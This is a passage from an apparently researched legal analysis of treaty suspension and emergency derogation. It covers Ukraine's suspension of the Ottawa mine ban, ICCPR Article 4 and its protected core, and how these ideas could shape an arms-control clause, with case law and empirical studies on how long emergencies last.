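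The two lawyers concede that an ordinary war would not satisfy Article 62, because states wrote the Ottawa Convention for wars. They note that the United States cited war as a changed circumstance in 1941, when it stopped applying a convention on how heavily merchant ships may be loaded, but they doubt that this precedent helps. They think the collapse of the security guarantees and an alleged genocide are more serious changes, but they do not claim that these satisfy Article 62.

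The changes probably don't qualify as unforeseen. Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict, whoever the enemy, and accepted a ban that applied "under any circumstances" with that in mind. According to Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty*, governments negotiating the convention in 1997 rejected a proposal to allow suspension in conflicts with states outside it. Ukraine's situation is close to the one that proposal covered, so it is hard to claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

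Ukraine's delay also weakens its case. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to plead changed circumstances if it learns of the change and then acts as though the treaty still applies. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine kept destroying mines, cutting its stockpile from about 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. It is uncomfortable that good behaviour should count against a state. Ukraine could reply that it warned the other parties in 2016 and 2018 that a non-party's aggression was making the convention unworkable, and got no answer.

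Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that Article 73 excludes war from the changes that Article 62 covers. This defeats a claim based on the Vienna Convention alone. But Article 73 leaves open how war affects treaties, so Ukraine could still rely on customary law. Its foreign ministry has invoked the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, as RBC-Ukraine reported, and the ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, repeated the point in April 2026. Article 14 of the Commission's draft would support this argument, but the limit in the commentary protects treaties like a mine ban that binds armies at war.

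### The other parties object

Ukraine had also skipped most of the Vienna Convention's procedure, because it gave no reasons in its notice and did not wait for objections. *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, reports that Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland submitted formal objections. Responsible Statecraft also lists Australia, Britain, France and Ireland among the countries that sent objections or other critical messages. The objections obliged Ukraine to seek a settlement. The UN's disarmament chief had already written in July that the parties would need to settle any dispute among themselves.

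The International Campaign to Ban Landmines argued that suspension could amount to a reservation, which the convention prohibits. A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty, but a right to use mines in any war would have the same effect. Critics also quoted a warning from the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, that states should not pull away from treaties written for "humanity's darkest days". She gave that warning in July 2024, while Lithuania was deciding whether to leave the cluster munitions convention. She was speaking about humanitarian law generally, a year before Ukraine acted.

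In December 2025 the parties met without Ukraine and declared in their final report that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". They called on Ukraine to engage further with the convention. The two Ukrainian defence ministry lawyers had correctly predicted that such a meeting would have little influence. It cannot rule on violations, and in their view it had ignored the aggression against Ukraine for ten years.

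A year later, neither side had changed its position. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Ukraine still claimed the suspension was in force, a position it had by then held for sixteen months. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including drone-delivered types. Some of this began before the suspension. The Biden administration announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine was investigating reports that its own forces had fired mines around Izium in 2022.

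### Whether the bar drove states out early

No party has left the Ottawa Convention during a war, so the bar on wartime withdrawal has formally held. But Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention instead. The bar may still matter after the war, because the other parties can then demand that Ukraine destroy its mines without first persuading it to rejoin. The Ukrainian government has said it intends to comply.

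The bar may also have done harm elsewhere by encouraging states to withdraw before a war began. A state that fears invasion has reason to leave a treaty like this one while it still can, and the five could see what had happened to the neighbour that stayed. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the five had left so as not to miss the chance to defend themselves. That sounds as if his government feared losing the option to withdraw, though he might have said the same if he simply wanted mines.

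Production schedules suggest that most of them would have left anyway. The convention bans making and storing mines as well as laying them, so a government that wants mines on the first day of a war has to leave well beforehand, whatever the exit clause allows. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, starting in 2026, and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Finland expects to need more than two years between notice and production, so a right to leave during a war would have been nearly useless to it.

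The bar on wartime withdrawal may have brought the Ottawa exits forward somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have caused them. The five states stayed for over three years after February 2022, when the fear of getting trapped should have been acute. States also often leave arms treaties in peacetime without any such pressure, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, neither of which had a wartime bar. A cleaner test would need a similar treaty without the bar, but the cluster munitions convention has the same one.

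This makes a bar on wartime withdrawal a poor tool for limiting weapons that take years to build. The states it is meant to bind will have left before it applies, and a state that misjudged the danger will look for another way out of the treaty. The bar works much better for rules on conduct, such as the treatment of prisoners, because no government needs years of preparation to break them.

### Whether one exit prompted the next

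For 26 years nobody gave notice under the Ottawa Convention, and then five states did so within 54 days. If five notices had fallen at random and independently between the convention's entry into force in March 1999 and Poland's notice, about 9,669 days later, the chance of all five landing in a stretch that short would have been roughly

5 × (54 ÷ 9,669)⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹,

or one in 200 million. The exits were obviously connected. But the calculation cannot distinguish between states copying one another, states deciding together, and states reacting separately to the same threat.

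Waves of exits also occur for harmless reasons. Helfer describes groups of states leaving an old treaty together to join its replacement, which continues their cooperation. This doesn't explain the wave of withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, because there was no replacement treaty to join.

The shared threat from Russia, which all five states border, explains much of why they left. By late 2026 no party elsewhere had followed them, though at least a few would probably have done so if one withdrawal simply led to another. The convention still had 162 parties. Three had joined during the previous reporting year, including Lebanon, which joined in the middle of a conflict. But the threat alone did not decide the matter, because Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed and objected to Ukraine's suspension.

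Responsible Statecraft attributes the later withdrawals to imitation, arguing that the mild reaction of Lithuania's allies to its exit from the cluster munitions convention taught other governments that leaving would have few consequences. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so nobody can check whether they would have followed Lithuania out of it. Four governments also recommended leaving in a single statement, which looks more like a joint decision than a chain in which each reacts to the last.

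Ukraine provides the best evidence that one exit encourages another. Its officials repeatedly cited the five withdrawals, and two lawyers from its defence ministry called them "arguably the last straw". But Ukraine was fighting a war on its own territory and had much stronger reasons to leave than its neighbours' example. The withdrawals probably made its decision easier to defend at home and abroad without being the reason for it.

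A drafter can prepare for several parties leaving together without knowing which explanation is right. If Arland fears Borovia's missiles, the other parties within range will fear them too, so a treaty designed to survive the loss of one member out of ten may have to survive the loss of four.

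## Writing a derogation clause with a protected core

Ukraine wanted to suspend the mine ban during a war and resume it afterwards, but the Ottawa Convention had no clause allowing that. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966) has such a clause in Article 4. Because the covenant has no exit clause, Article 4 is the main relief it offers a government in a crisis.

### The conditions in Article 4

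A derogation under Article 4 has to meet six conditions:

- a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation";
- the government has officially proclaimed the emergency;
- its measures go no further than the situation strictly requires;
- the measures are consistent with the state's other duties under international law;
- they do not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin;
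- the government immediately tells the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and tells them again when the suspension ends.

Two documents explain these conditions in detail. One is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The other is the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), a text the UN circulated after 31 international lawyers produced it at a 1984 meeting in Siracusa, Italy. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists describes the meeting in *Siracusa Principles*. Neither document is a treaty, so a government can dispute what they add to Article 4.

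The proclamation requirement rules out secret emergencies. The Committee also expects a government to follow its own constitution when it proclaims an emergency, and the Siracusa Principles call for each country to set the procedure in advance so that ministers cannot invent one during a crisis.

The test of strict necessity covers how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it does. A government must meet the test when it suspends a provision, and again for each measure it takes under that suspension. If it validly suspends part of the right to liberty, for example, it still has to justify each kind of detention. Many articles of the covenant allow limits on a right in normal times, and where those limits would be enough, a derogation is not strictly required.

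The condition about other duties prevents a state from using the ICCPR to escape its duties under another treaty. A party to the Geneva Conventions must keep observing them whatever it suspends under the ICCPR. The Committee also mentions the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which has no derogation clause and which almost all parties to the ICCPR have joined.

The ban on discrimination is narrower than the covenant's general rule in Article 2, which also names political opinion, national origin, property and birth. The shorter list gives a government more room, for instance, to treat citizens of an enemy state differently in wartime, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

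Notification is the easiest condition for governments to meet, but they have often neglected it. The Committee complained in 2001 that many notices were too brief and that some governments had sent none. The Siracusa Principles call for each notice to include the emergency laws, the starting date, the expected duration, the facts behind the decision and the likely effect on rights. They add that a state that fails to notify may lose defences it would otherwise have. Ukraine's one-sentence notice under the Ottawa Convention gave no reasons, so it would not have met even the basic standard of Article 4.

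### What counts as an emergency

The best-known definition comes from the case of G. R. Lawless, a builder's labourer in Dublin. In late 1956 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an illegal armed group that wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland, resumed its attacks there. On the night of 3 July 1957, attackers ambushed a police patrol near the border and killed an officer. The Irish government then activated a 1940 law that let ministers detain suspects without trial, and used it to hold Lawless, who admitted having belonged to the IRA, from 13 July to 11 December.

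Lawless complained under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, whose Article 15 closely resembles Article 4 of the ICCPR. In *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights first held that his detention was contrary to the ordinary right to liberty, because nobody had brought him before a judge. It then considered whether Article 15 permitted the detention anyway. The Court defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. It found one in Ireland, citing the secret army on Irish territory, the harm that army's cross-border attacks did to relations with Britain, and the steady increase in violence since the previous autumn.

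The Court admitted that Ireland had kept its public institutions working more or less normally. It applied its definition less strictly than the wording suggests.

The English version of the definition also omits the word "imminent". The European Court of Human Rights' *Ghid privind art. 15 din Convenția europeană a drepturilor omului* (2026), a Romanian edition of its guide to Article 15, describes the danger as exceptional and imminent, as does the French text of the judgment. The Court now expects an emergency to be actual or imminent, although a state need not wait for disaster to strike. Anyone drafting a treaty in several languages should check that the threshold is the same in all of them.

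Under the more detailed definition in the Siracusa Principles, the danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify, nor does unrest that falls short of a grave and imminent threat. The Human Rights Committee adds that even a war justifies derogation only to the extent that it threatens the life of the nation.

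A court can review a derogation under Article 15, whereas a state that invokes a supreme-interests clause judges for itself whether the clause's conditions are met. In *Lawless*, the European Court of Human Rights held that it would decide whether a government had met the conditions for derogation, though it leaves national authorities considerable latitude.

### Why some rights are in the protected core

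Article 4 names seven articles, one of them only in part, from which no derogation is possible:

| Article | What it protects |
|---|---|
| 6 | The right to life |
| 7 | Freedom from torture, from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and from medical experiments without consent |
| 8, first two paragraphs | Freedom from slavery, the slave trade and servitude |
| 11 | Freedom from imprisonment for being unable to fulfil a contract |
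| 15 | Freedom from punishment under a criminal law made after the act |
| 16 | Recognition as a person before the law |
| 18 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion |

The Human Rights Committee gives two reasons for including rights on this list. Some, such as the right to life and the ban on torture, partly reflect peremptory norms, which are rules so basic that states cannot set them aside even by treaty. Others are included because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. The Committee's examples are Article 11, which bans jailing people for being unable to meet a contractual obligation such as repaying a loan, and Article 18, which protects freedom of belief.

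The Committee does not say which reason explains the other three articles. The Siracusa experts thought customary law also forbids slavery and retroactive punishment in all circumstances, which suggests that those two are on the list because they are fundamental.

A ban on torture may limit how a government can respond to an emergency, or at least its ministers may think so, because they will be tempted to use torture when they are most afraid. Protecting debtors from prison limits the response hardly at all. Negotiators should therefore find it fairly easy to protect duties that nobody would need to suspend, and expect most of the argument to be about duties that a frightened government would want to drop.

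A right in the protected core can still have limits. Article 18 allows some restrictions on how people practise their religion, and Article 6 allows the death penalty in countries that have not abolished it. A government may keep using these limits in an emergency, but it may not add to them by derogating. Negotiators can also write an exception for emergencies into the duty itself. Article 8's ban on forced labour, which is outside the core, exempts work that a government demands in an emergency threatening the life or well-being of the community.

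### Protection beyond the list

In General Comment 29, the Committee concluded that states also cannot derogate from parts of other articles. It relied partly on general international law, which requires humane treatment of prisoners and forbids hostage-taking, abductions and unacknowledged detention. It also used the definition of crimes against humanity in the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. If officials can be prosecuted for a forced deportation, for instance, their government cannot defend it as a derogation from freedom of movement.

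The most important additions concern the courts. The Committee reasoned that a government must not suspend procedures in a way that defeats the core rights. For example, the ban on torture does little for a prisoner who cannot reach a judge. Detainees must therefore keep the right to have a court decide without delay whether their detention is lawful. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and it must presume the defendant innocent. A trial that could end in a death sentence must meet all the covenant's fair-trial requirements, because the right to life is in the core. The government may adjust how its courts work during the emergency, but people whose rights it violates must still have an effective remedy.

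A government could object that the negotiators agreed on a list and left out the articles on detention, prison conditions and fair trials. The Committee has a good answer on detention, since torture and secret killing are much easier to hide when a state keeps judges from reviewing detention. Its reasoning is less convincing for some other additions, such as the ban on propaganda for war, which has a weaker connection to the rights on the list.

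The Siracusa experts had reached a similar result from the text of Article 4. They accepted that a government might limit the rights to liberty and a fair trial, but argued that denying certain basic safeguards could never be strictly necessary. This argument seems safer because it rests on a condition that every party has accepted and does not require a longer list of protected rights.

### The European and American versions

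The European negotiators based Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights on an early UN draft of what became Article 4 of the ICCPR, and Article 15 came into force more than twenty years before Article 4. The American Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1969, has a similar clause in Article 27. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has none, as the European Court of Human Rights notes in its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023).

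| Protected in an emergency? | ICCPR, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes |
| Freedom from torture and slavery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retroactive punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conscience and religion | Yes | No | Yes |
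| No prison for failing to fulfil a contract | Yes | No | No |
| Family, name, nationality, children's rights and political participation | Not listed | No | Yes |
| Court procedures that guard the core | By the Committee's interpretation | Not listed | Yes |

Article 15 has the shortest list, although later protocols add rules against the death penalty and against trying someone twice for the same offence. It also does not expressly require a state to proclaim the emergency. Proclamation can still matter indirectly, because Article 15 forbids measures that conflict with a state's other international obligations, which may include the ICCPR's proclamation requirement. In a 1993 case about Northern Ireland, the Court found that a British minister's statement to the House of Commons fitted the idea of an official proclamation well enough.

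A measure can fail solely because it doesn't meet the condition about other obligations. *Article 15* (European Court of Human Rights, 2026) lists an April 2024 case against Türkiye in which the measures were inconsistent with the country's obligations on diplomatic immunity.

Under Article 15, a state must also keep the Council of Europe's Secretary General fully informed of the measures it takes and its reasons for them. Ireland's notice in the *Lawless* case, sent twelve days after the detention powers took effect, was early enough. In a 1950s dispute over British emergency measures in Cyprus, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, considered a three-month delay too long.

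Article 27's threshold seems lower, since it covers war, public danger and any other emergency that threatens a state's independence or security. But its protected core contains many more rights, and it expressly includes the judicial guarantees essential for protecting them. The UN Committee had to argue for similar protection 32 years later. A drafter who wants the courts to stay open in an emergency should say so in the text, as Article 27 does.

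### A bombing in Arland's capital

An example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose bombs kill 300 people in Arland's capital, and police learn that a second team is preparing another attack. Arland is a party to the ICCPR, and its parliament proclaims an emergency under an existing law. The cabinet wants to impose a night curfew in the capital for 14 days and hold suspects without charge for 28 days, when the usual limit is four. It also wants interrogators to deprive suspects of sleep and keep them in painful positions until they talk.

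The danger would probably qualify as a public emergency, since Ireland's 1957 emergency qualified on weaker evidence. But an emergency does not justify every measure a government takes, so each one needs its own assessment.

| Condition | Curfew | 28-day detention | Coercive interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the protected core | Yes | Yes, but detainees must keep access to a court | No |
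| Derogation needed | Probably not | Yes | None is possible |
| Strictly required | While the second team threatens the capital | Only if a shorter limit would not work | Irrelevant |
| Consistent with other duties | Probably | Only if it is neither secret nor arbitrary | No |
| Free of discrimination | Yes, if it does not single out one religion's districts | Yes, if suspicion rests on evidence and not ethnicity | Irrelevant |
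| Notification | Needed only if Arland derogates | Immediate, naming the suspended provisions | Cannot make it lawful |
| **Result** | **Stands** | **Stands with safeguards** | **Falls** |

Arland probably does not need to derogate to impose the curfew. Article 12 already allows laws that restrict movement when this is necessary for national security or public order, and the Human Rights Committee thinks such limits are generally enough in situations such as riots and natural disasters. Arland must still show why the curfew covers the whole capital and lasts 14 days. If police catch the second team on the fifth day, the case for the remaining nine nights becomes much weaker.

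The government must also use the power for its proper purpose. *Domenjoud v. France*, a 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned home curfews under emergency laws that followed terrorist attacks. The authorities had imposed the curfews on people they suspected of taking part in violence during an international climate summit. To keep protesters at home, Arland needs evidence of the danger they pose, and the bombing alone is not enough.

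**Longer detention** requires a derogation from parts of Article 9, which entitles anyone arrested to be told promptly of any charges, and anyone facing a criminal charge to see a judge promptly. The government can cite *Lawless*, in which the European Court upheld five months of detention without trial. The judges accepted that witnesses were afraid, that evidence against a secret organisation was hard to collect, and that ordinary and special courts could not restore order. They also concluded that closing the border would harm the whole population more than the emergency required.

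The safeguards in Ireland also counted in the government's favour. Parliament received regular reports and could cancel the powers at any time. A detainee could take his case to a commission of one army officer and two judges, and the government had to release him if the commission found no reasonable grounds for holding him. The government had also promised to release anyone who undertook to obey the law, and Lawless went free after doing so.

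A commission like Ireland's would probably not satisfy General Comment 29, because it was not a court. Arland would have to let each detainee ask a court during the 28 days to order his release. It should also follow the Siracusa rules by recording where it holds each person and allowing contact with family, friends or a lawyer within three to seven days. The cabinet still has to explain why it needs 28 days, and the last 18 are hard to defend if police can search the suspects' phones in ten.

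The third measure, coercive interrogation, fails because Article 7 is in the protected core. Article 4 does not allow Arland to justify it by weighing one suspect's pain against the hundreds of lives that might be saved if he revealed where the next bomb is. The Siracusa Principles state that the core binds a state even when it claims to be saving the life of the nation. Ministers cannot know in advance that the suspect has the information or that he will tell the truth under pressure. An exception for desperate cases would also encourage them to claim it every time.

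Interrogators could still question a detainee at length without mistreating him, so the dispute would be over where mistreatment begins. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that British interrogators in Northern Ireland had used inhuman and degrading treatment, but not torture, when they subjected detainees to hooding, loud noise, wall-standing and deprivation of sleep, food and drink. The methods still breached the Convention, which bans both kinds of treatment and allows no derogation from either ban.

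### What an arms treaty could borrow

Arms negotiators could adopt much of this structure. In the missile treaty, the necessity test would apply to the size and type of any increase above the cap. If Arland needed 200 more missiles to deter Borovia, it could not build 600 or add a type of missile with no defensive use. Arland would also have to try the treaty's ordinary allowances first.

The two reasons for protecting a right would also help negotiators choose a protected core. The core should include duties whose breach could cause lasting harm, such as the duty not to give missile technology to other states. It can also include duties that no emergency would require a state to suspend, such as answering an emergency telephone line. It should also include inspections, because they protect an arms limit as courts protect the ban on torture. Without inspections, the other parties could not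 tell whether Arland had built 200 extra missiles or 600.

Arland would have a serious objection to unrestricted inspections, because if Borovia learned the missiles' locations from a leaked report, it could destroy them in a first strike. The treaty could let inspectors count the missiles at a neutral site or delay the release of the missiles' locations, but it should not let Arland stop the count.

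Notification could follow the Siracusa list. Arland would have to state its reasons, the clause it was suspending, the number of missiles it planned to build, the starting date and the expected end date.

The human rights threshold would need more adjustment. Under the Siracusa Principles, fear of a potential danger is not enough, and a missile factory that will take two years to finish may be only a potential danger. But if Arland has to wait until an attack is imminent, it will not have time to build anything. An arms clause might let a state begin preparations once it showed that a specific weapons programme existed, and exceed the cap only when that programme reached an agreed stage.

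### When other parties can answer in kind

The human rights model has one major weakness as a guide for arms control, because a derogation from a human rights treaty gives other parties no reason to respond in kind. When Arland detains suspects for 28 days, the burden falls on people in Arland, and the other nine parties would gain nothing by detaining their own citizens in reply. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not let parties suspend the provisions of a humanitarian treaty that protect people, even after another party's material breach.

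Under an arms limit, the burden falls on other countries. Missiles that can reach Borovia can probably also reach some of the treaty's parties, which have to plan for how Arland might use them later. Their obvious response is to build more missiles themselves.

Such responses could leave Arland no better off. Suppose it worries about Borovia's 500 missiles and the 200 of one neighbouring party, in case the two ever act together. With 200 of its own, it is 500 short of their combined total of 700. If it builds 200 more and the neighbour does nothing, the gap shrinks to 300. If the neighbour matches the increase, the gap is 500 again:

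(500 + 400) − 400 = 500.

If two neighbouring parties match Arland, it is worse off than before, because the gap grows from 700 to 900. This assumes all its neighbours might fight it at once, which is pessimistic, but defence ministries often plan for bad cases. Arland might still gain if it feared only Borovia, but the cap would then have failed for several parties because of a danger that began with one outsider.

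The old GATT safeguards clause that Helfer describes allowed other parties to respond in kind, within limits. But a tariff can be removed as quickly as it was imposed, whereas the other parties would have to persuade a state that has built 200 missiles to dismantle them, and each party will want the others to disarm first.

An arms clause therefore needs a rule on how other parties may respond, unlike a human rights clause. If the treaty forbids any response, Arland's neighbours may refuse to join or leave when Arland suspends the cap. If it lets all nine match the increase, one emergency could add 2,000 missiles. A narrower rule could allow a response only from parties within range, and only up to the number of new missiles that could reach them. Arland would then have a reason to choose shorter-range missiles, or to base them where they threatened only Borovia.

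## Limiting how long an emergency lasts and who reviews it

Suppose Arland suspends its missile cap for six months and builds only shorter-range missiles. Five years later it is still renewing the suspension, although Borovia closed its factory in the second year. When the other nine parties ask for evidence of danger, Arland replies that it alone can judge its security. Courts and other bodies that apply human rights law and trade law have dealt for decades with emergencies that never end and with governments that refuse to let anyone question them.

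### Which governments derogate, and for how long

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), collected the derogation notices that governments had filed under the ICCPR and the European and American human rights conventions. They counted 586 derogations by 33 states, 264 of them by Peru. They also searched the US State Department's yearly human rights reports for emergencies, whether or not the government had declared one. They found 1,193 country-years (one country in one year) between 1977 and 2007 in which a treaty party had an emergency and could have derogated. Governments derogated in only about a fifth of them.

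The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a country changes the odds of a derogation when the others stay the same. Stable democracies had about 2.5 times the odds of other states. Countries whose courts could rule on the executive's actions had about twice the odds of those whose courts could not. The two features mattered most together. A stable democracy without such a court had roughly a seventh of the odds of one with such a court. The measure covers only a court's formal powers, so it also counts courts that never dare to use them.

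Courts also seem to affect whether governments say how long a derogation will last. Among states that derogated, notices were about 30 percentage points more likely to give an expected duration where courts could review the executive. Opponents can then hold the government to the stated end date.

Democracy and strong courts did not reliably make derogations shorter. Violence was a much better predictor of how long one lasted. Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom all derogated for at least five years running while they were stable democracies with strong courts, and Israel's 1991 derogation was still in force when the data ended. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that several of these governments faced attacks from abroad or a series of separate threats, and that some narrowed their measures over time. Turkey lifted restrictions in several provinces in 1991, and a year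 later it restored all but one of the suspended rights in the rest. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results and admit that some long derogations remain unexplained.

### What happens to rights during an emergency

A state may derogate for a long time in good faith if the danger also lasts a long time. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, therefore looked at conduct rather than duration. Using a global sample from 1981 to 2008, he tested whether governments violated particular rights more during the periods for which they had notified a derogation from the ICCPR. As in his 2011 study, autocracies committed more violations during these periods, even of core rights, and democracies did not. Anocracies, regimes between democracy and autocracy, increased violations of some core rights and of some rights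 that the covenant lets them suspend.

Richards and Clay (2012), in *An Umbrella With Holes*, studied seven core rights in 195 countries from 1996 to 2004 and found that protection of these rights in declared emergencies was "anemic, at best". This does not show that derogating caused the abuse. An autocrat who declares an emergency may be facing an uprising that he would have met with torture even without derogating. But if the ban on suspending these rights had worked as its drafters hoped, protection of them should not have worsened, whatever the cause. A list of forbidden acts evidently does little to restrain a government that nobody in its own country can hold to account.

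### Emergencies that nobody notified

A 2025 report by the International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, distinguished three kinds of emergency: those that governments declare and notify, those they declare at home without notifying, and those they never declare. Many emergencies during the Covid-19 pandemic were of the second kind. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 derogated from the ICCPR between January 2020 and June 2021 (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024, *Pandemic Pass?*). Governments in the Americas were the most willing to notify. By early May 2020, half of the American Convention's 24 parties had suspended rights under it, compared with 21 per cent of the European Convention's parties and 8 per cent of the ICCPR's (Helfer, 2021, *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*).

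Some of the other states had no need to derogate, because the ICCPR's ordinary limits on rights already covered public health measures. Their emergencies were not necessarily unlawful, but they left outsiders without a formal list of the suspended rights or a date on which to ask for their restoration.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared states that derogated with states that did not, across 139 countries in the first 69 weeks of the pandemic, controlling for cases, deaths and each country's respect for the law. States that derogated were more likely to ban gatherings, close public transport and restrict movement inside the country. They also had an 86 to 89 per cent chance of having no violations on time limits, compared with about 66 per cent for states that did not derogate.

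Derogating and non-derogating states did not, however, differ measurably in how often they violated core rights. Derogating states were slightly less likely to discriminate at first, but the gap had closed by June 2021. They also seem to have enforced their rules more abusively, and *Pandemic Pass?* suggests this may be because police officers know little about the notices their diplomats send to New York. The paper's abstract claims that non-derogating states were more likely to violate core rights, but its analysis does not support this. The paper also warns that its results are descriptive, so they do not establish cause. For example, a government that already planned a short emergency would have found it easy to file a notice with an end date.

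The pattern of which governments derogate also changed during the pandemic. The same three researchers found in *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) that governments at high risk of eroding their democracies were more likely to derogate. Those that derogated discriminated less than those that did not, although derogation notices did not always protect the press. The researchers' index of democratic erosion is based partly on rights violations during the pandemic, so it cannot fully separate erosion from those violations.

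Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, used more than 70,000 daily observations and found that governments became more likely to derogate as the World Health Organization (WHO) issued more statements and as worldwide deaths rose. The severity of the outbreak at home generally did not predict derogation. The WHO had issued 73 statements by 10 March 2020, when Guatemala became the first state to derogate. Statements and worldwide deaths both accumulated over time, so their apparent effects may partly reflect the passage of time. Still, the finding suggests that governments will listen to a technical body about when an emergency exists, and a treaty could have such a body announce when one is over.

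### Turkey and Ukraine

Part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow the government on 15 July 2016. The government declared an emergency within a week and notified the Council of Europe, and its later notice to the United Nations listed 13 articles of the ICCPR. The emergency had three-month terms, which parliament renewed seven times before it ended in July 2018. On paper, the clause seems to have worked as intended.

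In those two years, however, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree, many of them named in lists attached to the decrees. In October 2016 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that it had no power to review such decrees, abandoning its own case law from the early 1990s. Days after the emergency ended, parliament passed a law that kept some of the powers for another three years. Ending the emergency therefore did not end everything the government had done under it.

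Ukraine has renewed its emergency far more often. Martial law began on 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion, and the renewal of October 2026 was the 21st, according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy signed decrees extending martial law and mobilization until January 29, 2027* (2026). Nearly all the terms have lasted 90 days. When the current term ends, martial law will have run for 1,800 days. The emergency is still real, since the invasion that justified the first term is still going on.

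Ukraine has also kept its notices up to date. The Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* includes a notice dated 11 May 2026, a week after a new term began. Ukrinform's *MFA clarifies what it means to derogate from obligations* reports that Ukraine shortened its list of restrictions in April 2024, in what its foreign ministry called the twentieth update since 2015.

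Ukrainian courts have continued to review the wartime measures, and their review has had real effect. In July 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule on what happened when a detention order expired and no court could consider the case. The rule lapsed three months later. Ukraine notified the other parties on 30 January 2025, in a notice circulated by the United Nations (2025). That was 104 days after the change took effect, which is slow for a treaty that requires immediate notice.

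Voters are a weaker check. Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law, so prolonging the emergency also delays the election in which voters might punish the government for doing so. Hafner-Burton and colleagues rely on voters to deter democracies from abusing emergency powers, but a long war can remove that safeguard even if everyone acts in good faith.

### What the European Court leaves to governments

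International judges have been reluctant to tell a government that it faces no emergency. In a 1978 case about Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that national authorities are closer to events and so "in a better position than the international judge" to decide. Lawyers call this leeway the margin of appreciation, or margin of judgement. It covers whether an emergency exists and, to a lesser extent, what to do about it.

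*A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) shows how the Court divides these questions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the home secretary indefinitely detain foreign nationals whom he suspected of terrorism but could not deport, usually because they might be tortured on their return. British citizens suspected of the same things stayed free. The government derogated from the right to liberty. Hafner-Burton and colleagues recount that the home secretary told the public his head would be "on the block" if he got it wrong. Most of the detainees could not hold him to account at an election, because as foreigners they could not vote.

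In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the detention scheme was disproportionate and discriminatory. Parliament replaced it in March 2005. Eleven of the detainees had meanwhile applied to the European Court of Human Rights, where the British government tried to challenge the Lords' ruling.

The European Court accepted that there had been an emergency. No other European state had derogated over the threat from al-Qaeda, but the judges thought each government had to assess the danger to its own people on the facts it knew. They also gave weight to the British courts' view that there was an emergency. The detainees objected that an emergency must be temporary. The Court answered that its case law had never explicitly required this, although the length of an emergency might affect whether the measures were proportionate.

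The Court then examined the measures closely and agreed with the House of Lords. The government admitted that the threat came from British citizens as well as foreigners. If it could manage dangerous citizens without detaining them indefinitely, indefinite detention could not be strictly required for foreigners who posed the same danger. The Court found that the detention of nine of the eleven was unlawful; the other two had left the country. It awarded each of the nine less than €4,000, a low sum because the government had acted in an emergency and in good faith.

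This approach lets judges review whether a measure fits the danger without having to second-guess intelligence reports. It is much less effective at ending an emergency. In *Marshall v. United Kingdom* (2001), which Helfer cites, the Court upheld detention without judicial review under a derogation that Britain had filed more than ten years earlier.

The Court was stricter about time in the Turkish cases. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018), it accepted that the attempted coup had created an emergency but held that this did not justify jailing a journalist for his commentary. *Baş v. Turkey* (2020) concerned a judge detained for about fourteen months without appearing before the courts that were deciding whether to release him. The Court reasoned that a government must meet a stricter test of necessity as an emergency subsides, even before it ends. A drafter could copy this rule by requiring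 new and stronger evidence for each renewal.

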